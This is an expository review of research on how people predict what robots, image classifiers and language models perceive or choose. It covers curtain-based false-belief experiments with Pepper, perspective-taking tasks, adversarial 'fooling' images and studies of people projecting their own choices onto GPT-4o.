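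Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people predict an unfamiliar robot by assuming that its senses are like their own, which is a form of projection. The three results do not support this equally well. Neither an ordinary camera nor a person can see through a blackout curtain, so a participant who knew a lot about robots and thought carefully about Pepper's cameras would also have looked at the left arm. The noisy containers are a better test. A microphone would pick up the sounds, but to find the ball the robot would also have to connect each sound with a container and realise that this mattered for the question. Participants seem to have assumed that it could do this.

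Participants' answers about the transparent curtain fit projection least well. A person can see through the curtain, but only six of the ten participants expected the robot to. Thellman and Ziemke interpret this as uncertainty about the robot's vision. Some participants may also have reasoned that a curtain drawn in front of a robot must be there to block its view.

### How far the curtain results reach

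These numbers are very small. On average across the test trials, only 38% of participants glanced at an arm in time. Eleven of 13 people expected the robot to be blind behind the blackout curtain, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 98%. For the transparent curtain, the share who expected it not to see could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so there might be a clear majority either way despite the even split. The people who did not glance at either arm may also have had no firm expectation, in which case the results overstate how readily people predict what a robot will do.

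The researchers staged the robot's answers in the videos, and the robot had no working vision or hearing, so participants' first predictions were neither right nor wrong. Thellman and Ziemke can conclude only that most would have been wrong about a robot that saw through cloth or could not interpret the sounds.

Pepper also has a head, two eyes and two arms, which may suggest human senses more strongly than a box on wheels would. Thellman and Ziemke expect their results to carry over to other robots and to real encounters, because a large review of false-belief experiments found that it matters little whether the character is a doll, a drawing or a real person. But dolls and drawn characters in such stories see what a person would see, so the review doesn't show how people reason about an agent whose senses may differ.

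Wang and colleagues had 41 students sit across a table of tools and parts from a real Pepper robot. The students needed particular items to build a model aeroplane. If they thought Pepper could see an item, they asked for it, and otherwise they said they would fetch it themselves. Without any aid, 66% judged correctly. They were fairly confident in their answers, averaging 5.7 out of 7.

The 66% accuracy may overstate how well the students understood what Pepper could see. Two of the four items were always inside its 54-degree view, one was always outside it, and one was outside it half the time. If the items came up equally often, a student who assumed that Pepper could see everything on the table would have been right about 63% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with students giving no thought to the camera, although Wang and colleagues do not report whether most mistakes came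 from assuming that Pepper could see an item it could not. Displays that marked the limits of the robot's view raised accuracy to as much as 95%.

### Watching the robot, or reading about it

Thellman and Ziemke gave the sixty participants from the two silent versions four more trials. Each time, the robot behaved as though its vision were unlike a person's, pointing to the ball's true location despite the blackout curtain and to the old location despite the transparent one. Across both groups, 26% of predictions were correct in the first trial, followed by 64%, 73%, 75% and 69% in the next four.

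Most of the improvement came after participants had seen the robot answer once. They may have inferred something about its vision, such as "it can see through cloth", or learned only a rule about its behavior, such as "it points to wherever the ball is". Both predict the same answers, but the rule requires no view about what the robot perceives. For the transparent curtain, the corresponding rule is "it points to where the ball was before".

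From the second trial onwards, participants could have predicted the robot with an even simpler rule, by expecting it to use the arm it had not used last time. This would have worked in both groups because the experimenter moved the ball from left to right in one trial and from right to left in the next, so the correct arm alternated. The experiment shows that people stop relying on a wrong assumption when a robot's behaviour contradicts it, but it cannot show whether they replaced the assumption with a better account of the robot's perception or with a behavioural rule.

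A different final trial, in which a person stands behind the blackout curtain and waves, could have helped separate these possibilities. A participant who has concluded that the robot sees through cloth should expect it to react, while one who has learned only that it points to the ball has no reason to expect a reaction. Even the first participant might be wrong, since the robot could be locating the ball with a tag inside the ball or a second camera in the ceiling.

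In the last experiment, 65 new participants each watched the blackout, transparent and noisy versions. Before each video, about half of them read a sentence about the robot's senses, such as that it "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". Those who read this information made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), and the others made 16 out of 36 (44%). The difference was not statistically significant overall, but the information clearly helped with the blackout curtain, raising the share of correct predictions by 42 percentage points.

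Thellman and Ziemke suggest that people's assumptions may be strong enough to persist despite what they read. They have too little data to settle this. In samples of this size, a difference of 19 points is compatible with anything from no benefit to a benefit of about 40 points. The estimate is even less certain because some participants contributed more than one prediction. More tellingly, over a third of the predictions were wrong even though the participants had just read a sentence containing the information they needed. Knowing a fact about a robot's sensors may not be enough if a person has only a few seconds to apply it.

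### Taking a robot's point of view

What a robot can see also depends on where it stands and which way it faces. Psychologists call working this out visual perspective-taking, and have studied whether people do it for robots without being asked. In one test, a robot sits across a table from the participant, and a numeral on the table looks like a 6 from the participant's side and a 9 from the robot's. Participants say which number they see. An answer of "9" suggests they have taken the robot's point of view. *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective* reports that more people answered "9" when a short video showed the robot looking at the numeral, or looking at it and reaching for it. Still pictures of the same actions made no significant difference.

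The psychologists Xuan Zhao and Bertram Malle found that people were more likely to take the perspective of robots that looked more human. Zhao presented the research in *How do robots and humans interact*, an SPSP conference report. *Can It See or Just Look?* (Fărăgău, Boudhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants also took the perspective of a human-like doll, whether the researchers called it a robot or a mannequin, but not that of a cat or a box-shaped robot. Zhao and Malle concluded that a human-like appearance is enough. On this "mere-appearance" account, people habitually take other people's perspectives, and things that look like people trigger the habit.

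This is a serious objection to treating perspective-taking as evidence that people model a robot's perception. Anyone who thinks about it knows that a mannequin sees nothing and a cat sees well. Fărăgău and colleagues report that Basil Wahn and collaborators found something similar with a humanoid robot, which influenced participants' responses whether it was switched on or off.

Wahn's group used another common test, the dot task. Participants see a picture of a room with up to three dots on the walls and a figure in the middle facing one wall. They check the number of dots, sometimes from their own view and sometimes from the figure's. People are often slower to report their own count when some dots are behind the figure, as if the figure's view were interfering.

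Researchers disagree about whether robots produce this effect. In *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective of Humanoid Robot Avatars* (2021), Xiao and colleagues found the effect for human figures but not for humanoid robots. Wahn, Berio and colleagues (2022), in *Try to see it my way*, reported that people do take a humanoid robot's perspective. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Good to see you R2-D2*, suggest that the results may conflict because the head and face of Xiao's robot were a single colour, so participants may not have been able to tell where it was looking.

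*Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* (Blech, Lembcke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect depends on a human-like appearance. It used a robot with a box-shaped body on wheels, which participants rated below 2 out of 5 for human-likeness. In two online experiments with 120 and 113 participants, the robot slowed people's reports of their own count, and its effect was not significantly smaller than a human figure's. The robot's effect was weaker in the first experiment (0.17 standard deviations, against 0.43 for the human) but nearly equal in the second (0.32 against 0.38).

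Blech and colleagues had predicted a larger effect for the human figure. They now favour the explanation that the figure's direction draws people's attention to one wall, much as an arrow would, without their thinking about anyone's mind. Gardner and Thorn (2024), in *Submentalizing*, likewise argue that general processes such as attention can explain spontaneous perspective-taking.

A less discussed result from Blech and colleagues is more directly relevant to projection. Participants' own view interfered much more when they reported the robot's count than the robot's view did when they reported their own. They were about one standard deviation slower to report the robot's count when the robot could not see all the dots they could, but they still made few mistakes. So people can set their own view aside when they know exactly what the robot sees, but it takes effort.

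### Looks, or signs of perception

Hu and colleagues argue that a machine's actions matter more than its looks. In their main task, participants pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a square. A figure on the screen lay on its side, so squares above and below the centre were to its left and right. If participants adopt the figure's viewpoint, they should respond faster when the correct key matches the square's side from that viewpoint, for example when they must press the left key for a square on the figure's left.

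When the figure was a simple black circle, 36 participants were faster only if it both looked at the square and reached for it, and the advantage was just 5 milliseconds. With a mechanical robot with a camera for a head, the advantage was 10 milliseconds for looking and reaching together, 5 for looking alone, and not significant for reaching alone. In a further experiment, the advantage appeared when the robot looked before it reached but not when it reached first. Hu and colleagues conclude that people take a machine's perspective when its behaviour appears to result from its perception.

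The order effect is hard to explain by appearance, since the robot looked the same in both cases. It is also the closest this research comes to showing that people respond to a link between what a machine detects and what it does. However, when Hu and colleagues moved to the dot task, their two measures gave conflicting results. A robot with arms but no camera did not significantly slow participants' reports of their own count, which fits the theory. But participants' error rate rose from about 3% to 14% when some dots were behind that robot, much as it did for the robots with cameras. Dots spread over two walls may simply be harder to count, regardless of what stands between them.

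Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Make Robots Intelligible?*, then varied the timing. Among 216 participants, the advantage disappeared when the robot's arm moved more than 600 milliseconds after its camera. In another experiment, the robot sometimes failed to act on what it had looked at, and the advantage persisted only if its actions matched its gaze more than 90% of the time. These limits are approximate because only 24 people saw each delay and the effects amount to only milliseconds.

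Beliefs about a machine may matter too. Fărăgău and colleagues tried to test this by removing a robot's eyes and telling participants that it could not see. The dot-task effect was significant for the 17 people who saw a robot with eyes but not for the 18 who saw the one without. However, the difference between the groups was far from significant, and the researchers had changed both the robot's looks and the participants' beliefs. Loy and Demberg (2023), in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication*, give better reason to think that beliefs matter. They found that how people interpreted spatial language from a computer partner depended on how sophisticated they thought the computer was.

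Most of these robots were pictures on a screen. *More Than Meets The Eye* (2024) suggests that this may be why appearance seems to matter much more than the robot's abilities. A person who shares a room and a task with a robot has more reason to care what it detects.

Even if people do spontaneously take a robot's perspective, they could do so by projection, imagining themselves in its place. In the dot task, the researchers stipulate that the robot sees only the wall it faces, so participants can work out its count this way. Projection would give the wrong count for a robot with a second camera at the back. It could also mislead people about the numeral on the table, which a robot might register as a 9, as a 6 that it has rotated, or as an unimportant dark mark. The students who faced Pepper could see where it stood and which way it was looking, but they needed to know how wide its view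 was, and they could not learn that by imagining themselves in its position.

### Suspecting that the robot suspects

A belief about a ball's location is a first-order belief, while a belief about what someone else thinks or intends, such as "this person is trying to trick me", is second-order. Thellman and de Graaf (2023), in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report an online experiment on whether people attribute such beliefs to robots. In a video, a person distracts the robot Pepper and moves a ball from under a blue cup to a red one while Pepper looks the other way. Of 155 participants, 19% explained Pepper's next action by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it.

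These participants considered more than what the robot could see. They assumed that it had a concept of deception and could apply it to the person in front of it. Thellman and de Graaf think this credits robots with too much, since robots act mainly on beliefs about objects and events and have no working theory of mind. Their view was reasonable for a robot like Pepper. But a robot that runs on a language model might well detect that someone is trying to trick it, so whether the participants' assumption would be wrong depends on the robot's software, which an observer cannot see.

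Participants who thought the robot had suspected a trick were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later negotiation over how to divide resources. Perhaps an unfair offer seems more deliberate when it comes from a machine that understands deception. But the researchers did not control who attributed suspicion to the robot, and people who readily see intentions in machines may also be quicker to take offence at machines.

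The other 81% did not mention deception, but they may still have thought the robot could recognise it. Participants were explaining behaviour they had already watched, so the experiment does not show that people use second-order beliefs to predict what a robot will do.

### What drivers think a car detects

Cars are a useful comparison because they look nothing like people and drivers have a strong reason to care what the cars detect. In *Investigating Driver Perceptions of Semi-Autonomous Vehicle Sensing and Response Characteristics*, Mersinger (2025) asked drivers what a partly automated car can detect and tell apart in 28 driving conditions, and what they would expect it to do in 17 related scenarios.

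Drivers' answers fell into three groups: traffic infrastructure and other vehicles, moving hazards and vulnerable road users, and human interaction and context. This grouping suggests that people treat a car's perception as several abilities, rather than assuming it sees whatever a driver sees. They may trust it to detect a lorry, for example, but not to understand a police officer's wave.

Drivers who were more confident in using driver-assistance systems believed the car could detect more. Those with more experience of the systems were more critical, as were those with more education. Mersinger warns that the statistical model behind these links fitted the data rather poorly. The survey also didn't compare drivers' beliefs with what any particular car detects, so it cannot show that the critical drivers were more accurate.

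When drivers thought that the car could detect something, they generally expected it to respond appropriately, as a rule-following driver would. An eye-tracking experiment with a curtain relies on this inference from what a machine has detected to what it will do, without testing it. But in several scenarios, drivers' answers about what the car could detect did not match their answers about how it would respond. A driver can also correctly believe that the car has detected a cyclist but wrongly predict whether it will slow down. Drivers may also reason about a car's goals. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) found in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* that people explain such cars' actions by their purpose.

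## Predicting an image classifier's labels

It is easy to check whether people are right about what an image classifier has detected, because the classifier assigns a definite label to a picture that they can also see. No one could make this check in the curtain experiments or the survey of drivers.

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Many of the classifiers in this research are neural networks that learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Given a new picture, the network computes a score, z, for every label on its list and turns the scores into probabilities:

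P(label *i*) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to 1, and the network outputs the label with the highest probability. If the list held only "bagel", "pretzel" and "pinwheel", with scores of 6, 2 and 1, the network would output "bagel" with a probability of about 98%. This means only that "bagel" scores well above the alternatives, and the picture may not look very much like a bagel. A network of this kind cannot output "none of these", even when the picture is a golden blob.

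An adversarial image is designed to make a machine give the wrong answer. Some are "perturbed" images, ordinary pictures with small changes, such as a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". Others are "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a large set of fooling images, and described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

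### Thinking like a machine

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and says what they show, and that sometimes "gives surprising answers". They asked participants to "think like a machine" and guess its answer. Most of the experiments had about 200 participants.

In the first experiment, participants saw 48 fooling images that AlexNet, an influential early network, had misclassified. Below each image were AlexNet's label and a label chosen at random from those of the other images. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and they tended to choose the other label for only three images.

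Crude resemblance could explain this, since an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel because of its colour alone. The second experiment therefore offered participants the machine's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of them tended to pick the first. The third showed all 48 labels at once, and 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

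Zhou and Firestone then tried other kinds of image. Participants matched labels such as "robin" to pictures that looked like television static. They also guessed which wrong digit a network had reported for handwritten digits with altered pixels. Of the last two experiments, one used photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and the other used computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture, such as an orange that a network labelled "power drill". In each experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

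### Asking only what the picture shows

The most important result on how people make these predictions comes from a control condition. The researchers showed a new group the fooling images with all 48 labels. Instead of asking these participants to think like a machine, they asked only "What is this?" and which label they would pick if they had to choose one. In this group, 90% of participants agreed with the machine at above-chance rates, compared with 88% of those trying to think like a machine.

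The average scores are even closer. People who tried to predict the machine's label matched it on 4.86 of the 48 images, and people who just named the picture matched it on 4.78. So participants didn't need to think about the machine to succeed. They could do about as well by projection, choosing the label that looked right to them and assuming the machine had done the same.

This result means that a high score on the task is not evidence of representation inference, even though Zhou and Firestone called it a "machine-theory-of-mind" task. It does not prove that participants in the first group projected, because some may have tried to work out which features the network used and scored no better for it. Everyone also had some help, because all 48 labels on the screen were answers the machine had given.

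They ran this control only for the fooling images. In the experiments with altered digits, photographs and objects, participants couldn't choose the label they would normally give. Someone who saw a subway train with a noisy corner might have to choose between "milk can" and a random label, without the option of "subway train". Participants had to ignore the obvious content of the picture, but they could still compare the noise with photographs of milk cans on the same screen. The designers of this attack had noticed that the noisy patches sometimes look like miniature versions of the object named by the network's label.

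### How much people and networks agree

A participant can score above chance while agreeing with the machine on very few images. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine once on average, so two matches are enough. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing with the machine under this method, which also counted half of those with exactly one match. They reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's publicly available original data to find how often people and networks agreed on average.

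| Zhou and Firestone's task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, predict the machine | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, pick one of eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
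| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the machine on half or more of the images. Agreement also varied widely between images. A few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like the object named in the label. In the "What is this?" condition, agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and the most popular answer differed from the machine's for 79% of the 48 images.

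Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by obvious features such as colour. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". That label is easy to choose over "monarch butterfly", but harder to choose over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing curve. With ten images and four labels for each, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, and 28.5% when the researchers chose labels that shared a feature with the image. Guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer when choosing from all 1,000 labels.

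Agreement with the network also depended on which images were used. For each of ten categories, one group of people picked the fooling images that looked most and least like the object. Other participants then agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both sets. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like images, agreement fell to chance and was not significantly higher for any single image.

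Because a single network might be unusual, one experiment used 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random gave these images the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the other labels shared features with the image. People agreed with one another more often than with the networks.

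These experiments mostly measured how people themselves label the images. In an earlier version, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) told participants to choose the label that best represented what was in the picture, and participants in the later experiments with digits and static got much the same instruction. The results therefore show that people who assume these networks label images as they do will often be wrong, but not whether people trying to work out a network's encoding would do better.

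### What the original experiments established

Firestone reviewed the 2020 paper, and the journal published the reviewers' comments with the replies. In his comments, he argues that the critics were attacking a stronger claim than he and Zhou had made. He and Zhou wanted to refute the statement that the images were "totally unrecognizable", and it makes sense to count people for that purpose. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not completely ineffective, even if most of them lose very little.

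He adds that the task with 48 labels was meant to be hard, and that in the easier first experiment people beat chance on more than 85% of the images. He and Zhou had also used the images Nguyen and colleagues chose to publish, while his critics looked for images and labels that people would get wrong. Zhou and Firestone had themselves suggested that people were making educated guesses from a limited set of labels, and that the network might be doing something similar. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has to pick a label whether an image shows an object or only resembles it.

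Dujmović and colleagues agreed to drop the phrase "statistically unsound" from their draft and accepted that agreement above chance is compatible with the modest claim. But they pointed out that the phrase "surprisingly universal agreement" also appears in the original paper, and that its second experiment was meant to show that people respond to more than superficial features.

The modest claim holds up, because even in the reanalysis people agree with the networks more often than they would by guessing in every original experiment. But that claim is about the images, and neither side's data show that participants formed any view of how the network encodes them.

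The two sides also disagree about why people can't decipher some images. Zhou and Firestone blame the limits of the human eye in cases like the panda, where the changes may be too small for a monitor to display. Their critics reply that the same algorithm produces both images that people can decipher and images that they can't, and that other attacks only change an object's colour or pose. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* discusses the general problem of how to tell deep differences between people and machines from superficial ones. Under either explanation, an observer who projects will predict the wrong label if the network responds to a detail that the observer can't see, or sees but ignores.

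### Mistakes on ordinary photographs

Researchers can test whether people project their own beliefs onto a classifier only if the options include the label those people would choose themselves. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) included that label, using ordinary photographs and ResNet-50, a more accurate network than AlexNet. In one trial, the picture showed a barn, the options were "barn" and "flagpole", and the network had answered "flagpole".

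Yang and colleagues describe three ideal participants. The first guesses and is right half the time. The second has a perfect model of the network and is always right. The third recognises every object, assumes that the network does too, and so predicts all of its correct labels and none of its mistakes. The 76 people who received no explanation of the network were closest to the third. They predicted 85% of its correct labels but only 33% of its mistakes, where guessing would have predicted half.

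This is much more direct evidence of projection than the fooling images provide. The gap was also wider for familiar categories, as one would expect if people rely on their own recognition. But participants saw no examples of the network's answers and got no feedback, so they had no basis for inferring its representation, and projection was arguably the sensible strategy. Two thirds of the network's labels in the experiment were wrong, whereas a classifier in use might be right 90% of the time. At that rate, the same participants would have a fidelity of about 80%, but most of the network's mistakes would still surprise them.

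Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found the same pattern with unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently get wrong. When the network called an accordion a breastplate, for example, people tended to expect "accordion". According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant without any explanation would predict about 97% of the correct labels and about a quarter of the mistakes. (Saliency maps helped people to predict the mistakes in both studies.)

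*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reports a seemingly opposite result. In five experiments, people accurately predicted which natural photographs machines would misclassify and what the wrong labels would be. For instance, a machine might label a straw beach umbrella "broom", or a bird and its shadow "sundial".

The difference may come from the question people were asked. Someone who has to say which of two photographs a machine got wrong can pick the one that looks stranger. They are still projecting, but they are projecting their sense of how hard the picture is to classify rather than their view of what it shows. The paper suggests that people can sense this difficulty. People may also be able to see why a straw umbrella resembles a broom without expecting a machine to confuse the two, unless someone first tells them that it makes such mistakes.

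An observer also can't assume that a more accurate model will make more humanlike mistakes. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of people and image models and found consistent differences, even when a model was more accurate than people overall.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

The networks of 2019 took in a picture and returned a label. A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and returns text, which can describe something as looking like a bagel without being one. This removes the restriction that Zhou and Firestone thought might explain some of the strange labels.

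The mistakes have changed too. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (2026) compares older and newer captioning models' descriptions of the same scenes. An older model missed a flashlight and mistook a doorway for a mirror. A Gemini model found the flashlight but mistook a wall lamp for another gun. An observer might find the newer mistake easier to understand because it seems to fit the scene, but the study did not test whether anyone could predict it.

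Other mistakes come from text given to the model along with the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests in which ten models tended to follow the text when it contradicted the image. An observer who looks only at the picture cannot predict this. They also need to know what text the model received and how much weight it gives to each source. This problem did not arise with AlexNet, which took only images as input.

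Projection would still mislead people badly on some tasks. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people were right 79% to 87% of the time, depending on the set of scenes, while none of the models reached 40%. The strongest models were versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, so the gap may be smaller for their successors.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures of 24 multimodal models by cause. It attributed 53% to perception, such as missing a decisive visual cue or misidentifying a person, and 41% to a failure to infer something the picture did not show directly. Only 5% were errors of reasoning from correct facts. This suggests that an observer who assumes a model has registered the same scene they have, and looks only for errors in its logic, will miss most of its mistakes. These were tests of intuitive visual reasoning,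 so the proportions may differ on other tasks.

None of these studies asked people to predict a model's answers. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how algorithms would rank social media posts. Each of 1,250 participants saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher. Participants did best when they could recognise the concept behind the ranking, when that concept was a single idea, and when they applied it in the same way as the algorithm. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance.

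The complexity of the algorithm mattered less than whether its concepts matched people's own. People could predict some rankings by large language models but failed to predict some based on simple word counts. If the same holds for pictures, people could easily predict even a very complex vision model wherever its categories coincide with theirs, just by projecting their own categories onto it. People mostly failed when the concept was foreign to them, and the experiment does not show how they tried to make those predictions.

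People who rely on a vision system try to explain its mistakes. *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) followed people with low vision who used a phone app that highlights objects outdoors. Five of them developed theories about its errors and changed how they used it. Two believed that it recognised objects better when they asked it to look for fewer kinds. Another thought it became more accurate when she replaced solid highlighting with outlines, which didn't cover the objects. She may have assumed that the highlighting blocked the camera's view as it blocked hers, although marks on a screen would not normally do so. Two participants found no coherent explanation, and one of them was puzzled that the app marked some stair handrails as fences but not others. The study did not test whether these theories led to better predictions.

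### An experiment to separate the strategies

A better experiment would need a classifier whose encoding differs from people's in a known way, and participants would need a chance to discover the difference. Researchers could train two classifiers that both label ordinary photographs correctly, one relying on an object's outline and the other on its surface pattern. Each participant would first study one classifier's labels for several dozen pictures, some of them ordinary photographs and others combining two objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

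Participants would then predict the machine's answers to new pictures, without feedback. For someone who has studied the machine that relies on surface patterns, the strategies give these predictions:

| Test | Projection | Behavioural prediction, from labels already seen | Representation inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | "Cat" | "Cat" | "Cat" |
| New cat outline filled with elephant skin | "Cat" | "Elephant" | "Elephant" |
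| Teapot outline filled with strawberry skin, neither object seen before | "Teapot" | No basis for an answer | "Strawberry" |
| Whether the machine encodes that teapot more like a plain teapot or a strawberry | Teapot | No basis for an answer | Strawberry |

The options for each picture would include both objects and a third label that shares an obvious feature with the picture, so that participants could not succeed by elimination. A control group would see the same pictures and options but answer only the question "What is this?". The main groups would also answer this question after making their predictions, so that the researchers could measure each person's own view.

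Someone who projects will give the same answers whichever machine they studied. If people who studied the surface-pattern machine say "strawberry" and those who studied the outline machine say "teapot", they have learned something about that machine. They might still have learned only a general rule about its labels, so the last test is about something other than a label. The researchers could check those answers by comparing the network's internal activations, which participants would never have seen, across the three pictures.

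A version for vision-language models could use the pictures in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), which resemble famous optical illusions but contain no illusion. People read them correctly, but the tested models reported illusions that weren't there. After studying a model's answers to a few of these pictures, participants would predict its answers to a new one and to a plain picture that resembles no famous illusion. Participants who project their own perception onto the model would expect it to get both right, and those who have learned only that it makes mistakes would expect it to get both wrong. Those who have worked out that the model responds to the resemblance would expect a mistake only on the picture that resembles an illusion.

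## Predicting language models by projection from oneself

There is no right answer to how much a language model should bet, save or give away, so people cannot predict its choice by working one out. They might expect it to choose as most people would, or as they would themselves. These two predictions are usually the same when the model labels a picture, since nearly everyone who sees a barn calls it a barn, but they can differ here because people vary a lot in how much risk they take and how much they share.

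*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) distinguishes two forms of projection. In anthropomorphic projection, people overestimate how closely an AI's choices match those of people in general. In self-projection, they overestimate how closely its choices match their own. For example, a person might never gamble but know that most people gamble a little. They would be projecting people in general onto an AI if they expected it to gamble a little, and projecting themselves if they expected it never to gamble.

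### A model with two parameters

He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with a formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's actual choice − average human choice)

Both ρ and *r* lie between 0 and 1. A higher ρ means more self-projection. A lower *r* means more anthropomorphic projection, because the person allows for less of the AI's actual deviation from the human average. Someone with no misconceptions would have ρ = 0 and *r* = 1, and would predict the AI's choices exactly.

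In one of their problems, a participant has 100 tokens and decides how many to give to a stranger. Participants gave 27.3 on average, while GPT-4o, the OpenAI model whose choices they had to predict, gave 48.9. The AI's deviation was therefore about 21.7 tokens. For this problem, the researchers estimated ρ at 0.35 and *r* at 0.20. According to the model, someone who gives away 50 tokens will predict

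0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 27.3 + 0.20 × 21.7 ≈ 39.6

and someone who gives away nothing will predict 22.1. These people are predicting the same machine, but their answers are 17.5 tokens apart. The generous person comes closer to the truth, but only because GPT-4o happens to be generous too.

### What people expected GPT-4o to choose

He et al. recruited 300 US adults online in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices of their own, for tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then read that an AI chatbot had been given the same problems on behalf of a human user, saw the instructions it had received, and predicted its average choice. Each prediction within 10% of the true figure earned them 10 cents. They did not know that the chatbot was GPT-4o, which had no information about the participants and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

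| Problem | Own choice (average) | Predicted AI choice (average) | GPT-4o's choice | *r* | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet some of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
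| Give away some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give away some of 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, which double in value | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give away some of 100 tokens, which halve in value | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

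In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to participants' own average choice than to GPT-4o's. The published values of *r* make the predictions look slightly more accurate than they were, because the researchers calculated them from distances and ignored direction. In the first betting problem, GPT-4o bet less than participants did, but they expected it to bet more than they did. Their average prediction gives an *r* of about −0.22 in the formula.

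The researchers estimated ρ by comparing participants with one another. In all the problems except the prisoner's dilemma, each extra token a participant chose for themselves was associated with an extra 0.35 to 0.49 tokens in their prediction. These figures are probably too low, because a single choice is a noisy measure of what someone wants. Correcting for this noise in the betting and giving problems raised the estimates to between 0.41 and 0.55.

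Participants always chose before they predicted, so they may simply have repeated numbers they remembered. To check this, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, about giving away some of 200 tokens, for which participants only made a prediction. Those who had given more in the other problems expected the AI to give more here, while the size of their bets was much less closely related to their predictions. So participants were not just repeating remembered numbers, although someone who remembered giving 30 out of 100 could have scaled this up to 60 out of 200.

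### Oneself, or the average person as seen from oneself?

In September 2025, another 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other participants would choose on average. They relied on their own choices about as much as the earlier participants had when predicting the AI's choices. Across the nine problems, ρ averaged 0.46 for predictions about people and 0.39 for predictions about the AI. But predictions about people were far more accurate overall. For example, participants expected others to give away 24 of 100 tokens on average, and they actually gave away 20.

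Because ρ is so similar for people and for the AI, it is hard to say what self-projection consists of. Participants may have expected the AI to choose as they did. Or they may have expected it to choose like an average person, and used their own choice as a clue to what an average person does. This second kind of reasoning would also produce a ρ well above zero, even though it does not assume that the AI resembles the participant in particular. Researchers could test this by telling participants the average human choice before they predict the AI's. If participants were only using their own choice as a clue, ρ should fall to about zero.

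Familiarity with AI did not seem to help. People who used generative AI at least two days a week had a ρ only 0.06 lower than the others, which could easily be due to chance, and people with paid subscriptions did not differ at all. Neither group predicted GPT-4o more accurately. These comparisons between different people do not show how one person's predictions would change with feedback.

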